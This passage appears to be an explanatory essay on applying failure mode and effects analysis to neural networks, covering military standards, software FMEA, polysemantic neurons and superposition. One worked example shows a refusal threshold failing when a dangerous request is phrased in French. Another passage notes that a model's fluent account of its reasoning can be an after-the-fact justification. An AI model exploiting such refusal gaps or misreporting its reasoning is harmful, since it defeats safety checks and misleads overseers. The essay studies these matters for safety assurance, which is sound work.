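# Features and circuits as components in a failure mode and effects analysis of a neural network

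## How FMEA works and what a neural network consists of

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out, before a system enters service, how it can go wrong. They list the system's parts, write down the ways each part can fail, and trace how each failure affects the whole system. The US military wrote a procedure for the method in 1949, NASA adopted it for the Apollo programme in the 1960s, and the aviation, car and healthcare industries use versions of it today. Every version starts from a list of things to examine, which for a pump or a satellite comes from the engineering drawings.

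A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, has no list of components. Its developers specify an overall shape and then let an automatic procedure adjust a very large set of numbers until the program performs well. There is no design drawing that shows what any of those numbers is for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, have extracted several kinds of unit that might serve as components, including "features" and "circuits". Whether an engineer could enter these units in an FMEA worksheet depends on what the worksheet requires and what a network consists of.

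### The steps of an FMEA

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (MIL-STD-1629A, 1980) sets out the procedure step by step. The analyst first defines the tasks the system must perform, the conditions it will meet, the outputs each item must deliver, and what counts as a failure, stated as a performance figure with allowable limits. The analyst then draws two kinds of block diagram. A functional block diagram shows what flows between the blocks, such as power, air or signals. A reliability block diagram shows which functions depend on one another and which can work independently. Each block has a number that identifies it on every worksheet, so the analyst can use the diagrams to trace a failure from where it happens to the other parts of the system it affects.

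Each row of the worksheet covers one item, which can be a part, an assembly of parts or a function. Items are arranged in levels, from the whole system down to single parts, and the analysts must decide how far down to go. One of the standard's guidelines is to go down to the lowest level at which an item's failure could still be catastrophic or critical. The final report must name every item omitted from the analysis and give the reason.

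For each item, the analyst states the function and then the failure modes. A failure mode is the observable way an item stops doing its job, as distinct from the cause and the effects. Whether something counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of analysis. A broken spring is a failure mode in a table of valve parts, but a cause in a table of valves, where the failure mode is that the valve stays shut.

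To keep analysts from stopping at the obvious mode, the standard supplies a checklist of typical failure conditions for every item. For a relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure behind it gets too high, they come out like this:

- Premature operation: the valve opens while the pressure is still normal.
- Failure to operate when required: it stays shut when the pressure passes the limit.
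- Intermittent operation: it opens and closes erratically.
- Failure to stop: it does not close again once the pressure has fallen.
- Loss of output during operation: it opens, then jams shut while gas is still arriving.
- Degraded output: it opens only part of the way and vents too little.

A catch-all entry leaves room for conditions peculiar to the system.

The analyst then records the effect of each failure mode at three levels: the local effect on the item itself, the next higher effect on the assembly above it, and the end effect on the whole system. The analyst rates severity by the worst consequence that could result. Category I (catastrophic) covers failures that may cause death or the loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system. Category II (critical) covers failures that may cause severe injury or major damage that ends the mission, and category III (marginal) covers those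 that may cause minor injury or damage that delays or degrades it. Category IV failures lead only to unscheduled maintenance or repair. Further columns record how an operator would notice the failure and what would compensate for it, such as a backup, an alarm or an action by the crew.

The analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. The Department of Defense relaxes this rule in two situations that often coincide. If nobody can detect a failure, it can remain in the system until another occurs, so the analyst must look for a second failure that would make the combination critical or catastrophic. If the item is a backup or a safety device, the analyst must also assume that the problem it is meant to handle has occurred.

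Where data on failure rates exist, a companion procedure, criticality analysis, turns the rows into a ranking; the two together go by the name FMECA. The criticality of one failure mode of one part is

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the part's failure rate, t is its operating time, α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the probability that the failure, once it has occurred, leads to the loss in the severity column. The rates come from handbooks, tests or experience with similar parts. β is the analyst's own judgement, and so is α where no data exist.

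### One complete row

A laboratory gas cylinder illustrates what a full row contains. In an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025), the cylinder holds gas at 2,265 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and a regulator lowers the pressure for equipment with a design pressure of 50 psig. If the regulator fails fully open, the equipment is exposed to the cylinder's full pressure, so the guide calls for a relief valve. The causes in the row below come from the Space Shuttle's worksheet for a helium relief valve that serves the same purpose, *Failure Modes Effects Analysis* (2001). The other entries are illustrative and follow the columns of MIL-STD-1629A.

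| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | GAS-02-1 |
| Item | Relief valve between regulator and equipment |
| Function | Vents gas if the regulator lets through too much pressure |
| Failure mode | Fails to open when required (stays closed) |
| Causes | Binding, contamination, structural failure of a piece of the valve |
| Operational mode | Cylinder open, equipment under pressure |
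| Local effect | The valve vents nothing |
| Next higher effect | The gas line loses its protection against overpressure |
| End effect | None while the regulator works. If the regulator also fails open: up to 2,265 psig in equipment built for 50, possible rupture, possible death (double failure) |
| Detection | None in normal operation; a periodic test of the valve |
| Compensating provisions | No second valve; an operator who sees the gauge climb can close the cylinder |
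| Severity | I, catastrophic |
| Remarks | Consider a second relief valve; set a test interval |

The stuck valve alone has no effect that anyone in the laboratory could see. The analyst bases the row's severity on what would happen if the regulator also failed, which requires knowing what the valve is for. The standard uses a failed safety device as its example of an end effect that takes two failures, and the analyst has to mark such entries in the worksheet.

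*Failure Modes Effects Analysis* (2001), another Shuttle sheet, includes a longer chain. A relief valve on a liquid-hydrogen line fails to relieve, a dump valve fails to open, and a pressure sensor reads low, so the flight software never opens another valve. The possible results include a ruptured line, an explosion and the loss of the crew.

### Starting from parts or from functions

Analysts fill in the rows in two main ways. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists individual parts and asks how each can fail, usually working from the bottom up. The Department of Defense recommends this approach when schematics and drawings identify the parts uniquely. In the functional approach, the analyst lists what the system and its items must do, treats each function as an output, and asks how that output can fail. This approach suits systems whose parts can't be identified uniquely, or that are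 so complex that the analysis has to work from the top down. Analysts may combine the two.

Analysts can already do a functional analysis of a neural network. For example, refusing dangerous requests is a function of a chatbot, and "complies with a dangerous request" is a failure mode of that function. An analyst can write that row and grade its severity without looking inside the model, but the row doesn't show where in the model to look. Taking the analysis down a level means assigning functions to parts inside the model, so the functional approach then needs identifiable items as much as the hardware approach does.

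### What current practice keeps

The Department of Defense withdrew MIL-STD-1629A on 4 August 1998, according to the standards shop Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980). The department's *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval* (2011) lists it under "Canceled Without Replacement". Engineers continued to use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* includes a sample worksheet for a ballast system with column headings adapted from the standard, and Lindsey's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, still lists it among the applicable documents.

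Goddard's worksheet keeps the core of the older method, which is the item and its function, the failure mode, effects at three levels, a severity grade, and the assumption of one failure at a time. Lindsey adds ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting or preventing the failure. Their product, the risk priority number, helps engineers decide which problem to tackle first. A failure that disables a protection against a deadly hazard has its own type, with a severity of 4, one step below a failure that could kill directly. Suppose the relief valve sticks in one mission out of a hundred, which rates a 1 for likelihood, and nothing would reveal or mitigate the fault, which rates a 5. The row then scores 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 out of a possible 125. The low likelihood and the lower severity for a dormant failure both reduce the score, so a row that the 1980 standard puts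 in its top category can rank well down a list sorted by score.

MIL-STD-1629A explicitly excludes software. Lindsey includes it and describes five kinds of analysis that apply to both hardware and software: analysis of functions, detailed design, interfaces, procedures, and the harm that one system can do to another. Unlike a valve, software does not wear out. NASA's software engineering handbook describes it as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)".

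Two of Lindsey's ground rules fit neural networks badly. One excludes sabotage and misuse, but people routinely try to make public chatbots misbehave. The other assumes that every item can serve its intended purpose unless it has failed, but the internal parts of a neural network have no intended purpose in that sense.

### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a long series of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results together with a stored constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function f:

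output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves other totals unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so it outputs 4. The inputs 1 and 3 give a total of 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

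After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, while its outputs change. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point inside it for one input. This list is a vector, so the activation of a layer of 1,000 neurons is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. For example, measuring the activation (3, 4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and along (0.8, −0.6) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Much of interpretability research starts from the hypothesis that a network represents concepts, meaning properties of the input or of the output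 it is preparing, as directions. These directions need not line up with single neurons, and there may be more of them than there are dimensions.

### The transformer

Large language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

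stream after = stream before + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones, converts the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and uses those fractions to mix the information it reads from each position. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "France" and so carry information about France to the position where the model predicts the next word. The neurons then process each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next.

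Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so every later head and neuron can read what an early head writes, unless some later component cancels it. On a block diagram, each block would have an arrow to nearly every block after it. An engineer can draw that diagram completely and number every layer, head and neuron, but the function column of the worksheet would still be blank, because the heads in a layer typically share the same design and differ only in their weights.

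Training sets those weights. They start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network a piece of text, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the loss L = −log p. It then works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

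Training repeats this step over enormous quantities of text. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the rule for taking steps, but nobody chooses what a particular head or neuron will do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as layered nonlinear maps whose geometry depends on architecture, starting weights, optimisation, data and scale, and does not list a designer's intention for each part among these factors. To fill in the function column for an attention head, an analyst has to find out by experiment what the head does.

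## What an item must be for FMEA to cover a system

An analyst who runs experiments on an attention head and works out what it does has filled in one cell of one row. FMEA aims at much more. The foreword of MIL-STD-1629A gives the objective as identifying "all modes of failure within a system design", and analysts pursue it by going through a list of items one at a time. Whether the list can deliver this depends on properties that engineers rarely spell out, because pumps and valves already have them. Written out, the argument has five premises:

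- Coverage: together, the items account for everything that shapes the system's output.
- Identity: the analyst can tell each item from the others and find it again later.
- Function: each item has a stated job, so there is a difference between doing the job and failing at it.
- Traceable effects: the analyst can follow an item's failure through to the output of the whole system.
- Separability: failures start in single items, and the analyst can examine the items one at a time.

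If all five hold, going through the list covers the system's failures. Suppose a gas line with a regulator but no relief valve bursts. The list covered the line, so it included the regulator. The regulator was meant to keep the pressure below 50 psig, so "lets through too much pressure" was one of its failure modes. The diagram connects the regulator to the equipment, so the analyst could trace the excess pressure to the rupture. The analyst could find this failure by considering the regulator alone, and the laboratory knows which part to replace.

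When one of the conditions fails, analysts may still find many real failures with a worksheet, but they have no grounds to claim they have covered the system.

### Deriving the conditions from the standard

MIL-STD-1629A consists of instructions to contractors, and the five conditions are what has to be true for those instructions to achieve their aim.

To cover a system under the Department of Defense standard, an FMEA must record all probable failures, including those at the interfaces where the system depends on power, cooling or signals from outside. Analysts may keep the items large, since a row for an assembly covers everything inside it, so a neural network entered as a single item meets the coverage condition. But if the analyst divides the network into the units that researchers extract, and those units account for only part of what a layer computes, the rest is an omitted item.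 The standard requires a reason for any omission, and the analyst can't give one without knowing what the rest does.

An item needs a stable identity because analysts use its worksheet beyond the first version of a design. The department expects them to repeat the FMEA for every redesigned portion. For each critical item, they must also record which tests and inspections could detect the failure, and how the same or a similar design has performed before. An engineer must therefore be able to find the part listed in last year's worksheet, which is easy when the drawings identify it uniquely, as the hardware approach requires. A unit inside a network needs some other means of identification that works across inputs and, if the developers train the network further, across versions.

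The function column has to state what the item does and how that relates to the items it connects to, because the analyst derives failure modes by comparing the item's output with what the system requires. A relief valve that opens at 60 psig has failed if its function is to protect equipment built for 50 psig, but the same valve is working properly if the equipment can take 75 psig. Studying the valve alone would not show whether it has failed. In a trained network, where nobody assigned the functions, an analyst can infer a unit's function from what it usually does, but then has to decide whether unusual behaviour counts as failure.

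Analysts trace effects along the block diagrams. If they don't know what a low-level failure does higher up, the department lets them grade its severity by its effect at the lower level, but the row then doesn't show whether the failure endangers anyone. Analysts would need this exception almost everywhere in a transformer, because nearly every block feeds every later one and the diagram does little to narrow down where a failure goes. To trace a failure, they would have to measure how strongly each connection passes it on, and the answer could differ from one input to another.

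FMEA considers one failure at a time to keep the work manageable, and this rule depends on the items being separable. Clark's (2013) doctoral thesis at the University of Brighton, *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition*, analyzes a temperature-sensing circuit with three resistors, each of which can fail open or short. That gives six single failures and twelve pairs. With 1,000 resistors there would be 2,000 single failures and 1,998,000 pairs. An analyst can safely ignore most of the pairs only if they have no effects beyond those of the single failures. The rule also works only if the other items behave as usual when one fails. If they respond by behaving differently, the effect recorded in the worksheet depends on that response as well as on the failure.

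### Khlaaf's objection and the reply from software FMEA

MIL-STD-1629A does not apply to software, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that FMEA is no better suited to learned models. Hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation upsets a component, and engineers know from measurement how long such components last on average. Software fails systematically. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The fault is in the program from the time it is written, and it can recur whenever the same timing recurs. Unlike a worn valve, the program can't be fixed by replacing it with an identical copy, because only a design change removes the fault.

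Khlaaf also argues that because FMEA concentrates on parts, it misses failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers also can't, in Khlaaf's view, infer a learned model's behaviour from its design, which determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf would use FMEA only for component defects, as part of a broader assessment that starts from the system's hazards and the conditions in which people will use it.

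The point about random failure is weaker than it looks, because the Department of Defense counts design defects as failure causes, alongside physical and chemical processes. Listing items, failure modes and effects requires no probabilities. Only the criticality analysis uses failure rates, and the department allows a qualitative version where no rates exist. In that version, analysts sort failure modes into five levels, from "frequent", for a mode that makes up more than a fifth of the overall probability of failure, to "extremely unlikely", for one that makes up less than a thousandth.

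Systematic failures can also have a measurable rate, because the situations that trigger them turn up irregularly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, occasions on which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the number of events in a month as

expected events = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

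where t counts the months, and α and β take separate values for each company. A negative β means fewer events per mile as time goes on. After the researchers widened the margins of error to allow for extra scatter in the data, the rate still fell clearly at Cruise and Pony AI, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. These rates belong to the whole car on its usual roads, however. They don't give an engineer a rate for anything inside the network.

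Software FMEA takes the objection further by treating functions in a program as items. Clark treats software functions, electronic parts and mechanical parts alike, as components that each have a set of failure modes. The analyst groups a few components that work together, studies how the group misbehaves when one of them fails, and then treats the group as a new component whose failure modes are those misbehaviours. For instance, two resistors form a voltage divider, which becomes one component of an amplifier. The analyst repeats this step to build a hierarchy up to the whole system.

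Clark uses contracts to bring software into the hierarchy. A contract states what must be true when a program calls a function (the precondition) and what the function guarantees when it finishes (the postcondition). A violated precondition corresponds to a failed component, and a violated postcondition to a symptom of the group. One of Clark's examples is software that reads a sensor whose signal is a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A contract for this function might require a current in that range and guarantee a reading within some tolerance. A broken wire would violate the precondition by taking the current to zero, and a reading outside the tolerance would violate the postcondition.

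Khlaaf anticipates this reply in a footnote, explaining that work called "software FMEA" typically concerns industrial controllers and programmable chips, which are too low-level for most AI developers to call software. Clark's method applies to higher-level software, namely functions in ordinary programs, although its worked examples are electronic circuits and hybrids of hardware and software.

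The reply is limited by its reliance on contracts. A programmer who writes a function decides where it begins and ends and what it should return. That is also true of the code that runs a neural network, including the routine that multiplies an activation by a layer's weights. But that routine can fulfil its contract while the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, and nobody has written contracts for what the weights have learned to do. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about software engineering, where engineers typically treat a network as one monolithic function, so techniques such as repairing a single component don't transfer naturally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists decomposition as the first step of reverse engineering, and one of its headings states that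 current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations.

It may be impossible to write a contract for some functions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of recognising a pedestrian, a category that people learn partly from examples and that no complete set of rules defines. They suggest partial specifications instead, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. An analyst could write failure modes against a partial specification, but the list would be only as complete as the specification.

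Software FMEA therefore deals with systematic failure but does not answer the rest of Khlaaf's objection. Without a specification, the function condition fails. Clark's groupings help a little with emergent failures because the analyst studies how the members of a group act together, but this covers only the groups that the analyst thought to form. A failure that arises across groups still violates separability.

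### What analysts have done for learned models

As of 7 October 2026, no published FMEA appears to use learned features as its items. Learned features are units that researchers extract by training a second network on a model's activations. Safety engineers have used larger items and, in one early proposal, single neurons.

Salay and colleagues studied ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which requires analyses such as FMEA. They found that learned components have some faults of their own, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training data. If a neuron randomly changes its connections, however, that is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) covers this kind of fault and derives limits on how many faulty neurons each layer can contain before the result suffers. These limits don't apply to a network that runs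 correctly but has learned the wrong thing.

Salay and colleagues conclude that any fault can only raise the model's error rate, so there is a single failure mode, which is an incorrect output for some input. This amounts to an FMEA with one row for the whole model. The row is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer locate the fault.

Salay and colleagues also considered dividing the model up. They argue that if one network does the entire job, from raw sensor data to steering commands, the level of separately developed units "no longer exists". Researchers might extract units with distinct functions from the trained network, but they argue that these units lack identity because they emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change them arbitrarily. They therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs. They give no experiment to show how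 much the units change.

Certifiers of conventional software trace requirements to the code that implements them. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) proposed that certifying a neural network should include tracing each neuron to "features", the conditions under which the neuron becomes active. A complete set of these links would supply much of the function column in an FMEA. In a trial on a network that predicts motion in highway traffic from 84 input variables, available techniques could only partly trace neurons to features.

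Cheng and colleagues had more success with formal verification, a mathematical proof about every possible input in a given range. They checked how fast a network would steer the car to the left when another vehicle was already there. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data, and for five of them they found the highest sideways speed that the network could suggest. It ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, so not every network met the safety requirement. The calculation took about five seconds for the smallest of the five and 3.7 hours for the largest. It ran out of time on a still larger network, though they could prove that this network would never exceed 3 metres per second. The method treats the network as a single function and needs no list of parts, but it covers only the properties that engineers think to state.

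*Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, adapts the process FMEA that manufacturers use, in which each item is a step in making the product. It divides the making of a model into eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deployment and the analysis of feedback. Each step comes with failure modes and suggested remedies. Late data collection, for example, can leave a model with outdated information after the seasons change, so the team should set limits on when and where it collects data. If the timing of the camera, radar and lidar recordings doesn't match, time stamps can help to align them.

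The steps make good items because they have names, an order and stated functions, and engineers can inspect them separately. But the listed effects end at phrases such as "biased or incorrect models", from which an engineer can't tell what the truck will do. Schmitt and colleagues also report that Salay and others applied an FMEA to a classification model in 2019, with automated driving as the case study. They add that a recent ISO technical report mentions process-level FMEA of machine learning but gives little guidance on how to do it.

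Other lists start from the deployed application. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen failure modes of applications that use language models, including reasoning that drifts over many steps, calls to the wrong software tool, and changes in behaviour between versions. The AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues published in September 2026 has twelve failure modes, each with its typical causes, warning signals and controls. It has no column for the item, but assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the loop in which an AI agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. The smallest item in this area of the scheme is the model itself, alongside the data pipeline and the retrieval system.

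The "unsound reasoning" row comes closest to the model's interior. Its causes include unjustified leaps and invented premises. Its warning signals are disagreement from a program that checks each step, a mismatch between plan and execution, and contradictions when the model repeats the task. An engineer can observe all these signals from outside, mostly in text that the model writes about its own reasoning. Pan and colleagues caution that such a fluent account can be an after-the-fact justification and that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument. Catching the failure at its source would require a row for whatever part of the network produced the conclusion, which their worksheet lacks.

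## Why neurons and weights do not serve as items

Layers, neurons and weights are the obvious candidates for that missing row because they are already on the network's block diagram. They meet the coverage condition, since the network computes its whole output through them. Within one trained network they also meet the identity condition, because each has an address, such as "layer 12, neuron 340", that points to the same place whatever the input. However, the function column is hard to fill in for them, and this causes further problems with tracing effects and with separability.

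### Neurons without a single job

Some neurons have a function that an analyst could write down. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, clearly match one property of the picture, such as a curve. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments that found neurons dedicated to single high-level concepts in the middle layers of models. A curve detector could have its own worksheet row, since it can fail by staying inactive when there is a curve or by activating when there is none.

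Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons in the first layer of transformer language models as often extremely polysemantic, and in InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. Suppose a neuron responds to legal citations, Korean text and the names of rivers. If it doesn't respond to the word "Danube", an analyst can't tell whether it has failed. The analyst could enter all three responses as its function, but would have no grounds for thinking the list is complete.

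A coherent pattern in the inputs that activate a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron has a particular function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers compared the inputs that most strongly activated a network's neurons with the inputs that scored highest along random directions in the same space. They found coherent patterns about as often for the random directions as for the neurons.

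Attention heads and layers are not much better as items than neurons and weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that attention heads are also polysemantic, and that experiments editing single layers suggest a layer is too coarse a unit. Some representations appear to span several layers.

### Mixed neurons, spread-out concepts and superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of neurons. Writers often confuse it with two properties of representations, being distributed and being in superposition. A representation is distributed if the direction for one concept involves several neurons. It is in superposition if it holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so that some of their directions have to overlap.

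Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show that neurons can mix concepts even when the concepts' directions don't interfere. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a space of two neurons, so that each concept has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both concepts, and each concept uses both neurons. But the dot product of the two directions is still 0, so a measurement along one direction picks up nothing from the other concept.

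| Directions of the concepts | Polysemantic neurons? | Distributed? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No | No | No |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 and −1, on a single neuron | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) | Yes | Two of the three concepts | Yes |

In the rotated case, an analyst who finds the two directions can enter them in the FMEA worksheet instead of the two neurons, and each will have one function. In superposition, no choice of axes gives every concept its own dimension.

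A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the network is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite work on small models that had enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes put several concepts on the same neuron, and training can keep them there. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much rotation, redundancy against noise in training, and superposition each contribute to the mixing in a trained model.

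### Why a network might pack concepts together

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to show that superposition can arise and to find out when. They call concepts "features" and generate them artificially, so that they know the right answer. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each concept. A number is 0 with probability S, which is the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

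h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one concept, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its concept:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With 20 concepts, 5 dimensions and importances that fall by 30% from one concept to the next, a version without the ReLU always keeps the five most important concepts and drops the rest. The version with the ReLU does the same when all the concepts are always active. As the concepts become sparser, this version stores extra ones in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. These first form pairs that point in opposite directions, and later more complicated arrangements. A larger run with 80 concepts and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

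Sparsity matters because overlapping concepts cause errors mainly when they are active together. When only one is active, the others get a small false reading, which the ReLU can remove if it is negative. A negative bias b also removes small positive readings, but it weakens the true ones. If concepts rarely occur together, a network loses less by tolerating this interference than by dropping concepts.

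Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their toy-model results carry over to real networks. They expect the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to generalise, but are much less certain about the geometry of the features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis itself is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

### Three concepts in two neurons

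We can work through the last line of the table above by hand. Suppose two neurons, which can take negative values, represent three concepts. The direction (1, 0) means that the text is about cooking, (−0.5, 0.87) means that the request is dangerous, and (−0.5, −0.87) means that the text is in French. The directions are 120 degrees apart, and any two have a dot product of −0.5. To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero.

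| Active concepts | Activation | Readings for cooking, danger, French | Readings after deleting neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Danger | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| French | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Danger and French | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two neurons represent three concepts, and any concept that occurs alone can be recovered perfectly. If neuron 2 fails and always outputs 0, danger and French can no longer be told apart, while cooking is unaffected. The analyst therefore has to record an effect on two unrelated concepts in the row for neuron 2. The effect also depends on the input. Neuron 2 already outputs 0 on a dangerous request in French, so its failure changes nothing there.

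The effects in the last column depend on how the three directions lie relative to the neurons. Rotating the whole arrangement by 90 degrees would swap the two neurons' failure effects without changing any reading in the intact network. The row for neuron 2 therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates as much as any fact about cooking, danger or French.

The fourth line is worse for FMEA because it contains a failure but no failed part. Suppose the model refuses a request when danger reads above 0.7. It refuses a dangerous request in English, but the same request in French reads 0.5, so the model complies, even though both neurons and all the weights work exactly as training left them. An analyst who asks how each neuron could fail will not find this case, which violates separability.

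If concepts are only ever fully on or off, a more elaborate decoder could work out from that line that both concepts are active, because no other combination produces the activation (−1, 0). No decoder could resolve the last line. Shi and colleagues use the same three directions to show that the activation is the same when all three concepts are equally active as when none is.

### What later theory has added

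Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as having more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and also that some single decoder can recover each concept to a stated accuracy. They then ask how much overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products, added up over all ordered pairs, come to at least

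d(d − m) / m

For three concepts in two dimensions, the minimum sum of squared dot products is 3 × 1 / 2 = 1.5. The arrangement at 120 degrees reaches this minimum, with six ordered pairs contributing 0.25 each, so no other arrangement does better. For 10,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 90,000, spread over almost 100 million pairs, so the typical dot product can be as small as 0.03. Any two concepts then interfere very little with each other, but a reading of one can pick up a little from every other active concept.

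The number of concepts active at once therefore matters more than the number stored. Shi and colleagues (2026) report that a decoder consisting of a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k to read every combination of up to k active concepts. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation can work with a number that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Whether an input overloads the representation thus depends on the input and on how later layers read the representation, and a row about one neuron cannot record either.

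Storing concepts is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input. Braun and colleagues found that it did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others, and took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With a penalty that grows with the fourth power of the error, each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 functions. For the network trained with the fourth-power penalty, a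 worksheet with one row per neuron would list at least ten functions in every row, and each function would appear in at least five rows.

Weights have the same problem. In the example with three concepts, the matrix WᵀW contains a connection of −0.5 between French and danger, which exists only because the two directions share a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss such "interference weights" in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and have come to see them as a central issue for explaining a network's behaviour in general, beyond one example at a time. An analyst would have to work out whether this connection does anything useful before asking how it could fail.

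*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a trained network as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network in which every concept has its own neuron. If this is right, the larger network's neurons would make better items than the real ones. Researchers try to recover them with sparse autoencoders, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of the directions found so far have a single meaning, which is much less common among neurons.

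### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Even a complete list of directions might not be the right list. Early statements of the theory assumed that each concept takes up one dimension, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* considers that assumption refuted.

Days of the week are a convenient example, because a model can represent them as seven points on a circle. If Monday is day 0, then day k sits at

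(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

With the days spaced evenly around a circle, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). To find the next day, the model can rotate the point by a seventh of a circle, and the same rotation takes Sunday to Monday. Neither coordinate represents a concept by itself. If the second coordinate fails, Tuesday becomes identical to Sunday, Wednesday to Saturday and Thursday to Friday, and only Monday remains distinct.

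The natural item here is the plane that contains the circle, with failure modes such as "the angle is off by one day". An analyst who entered each coordinate separately would have two rows and no sensible function for either. Shi and colleagues cite evidence of concepts that span several dimensions and of quantities that vary along curves, but note that it doesn't establish how common they are.

### Removing transistors one at a time

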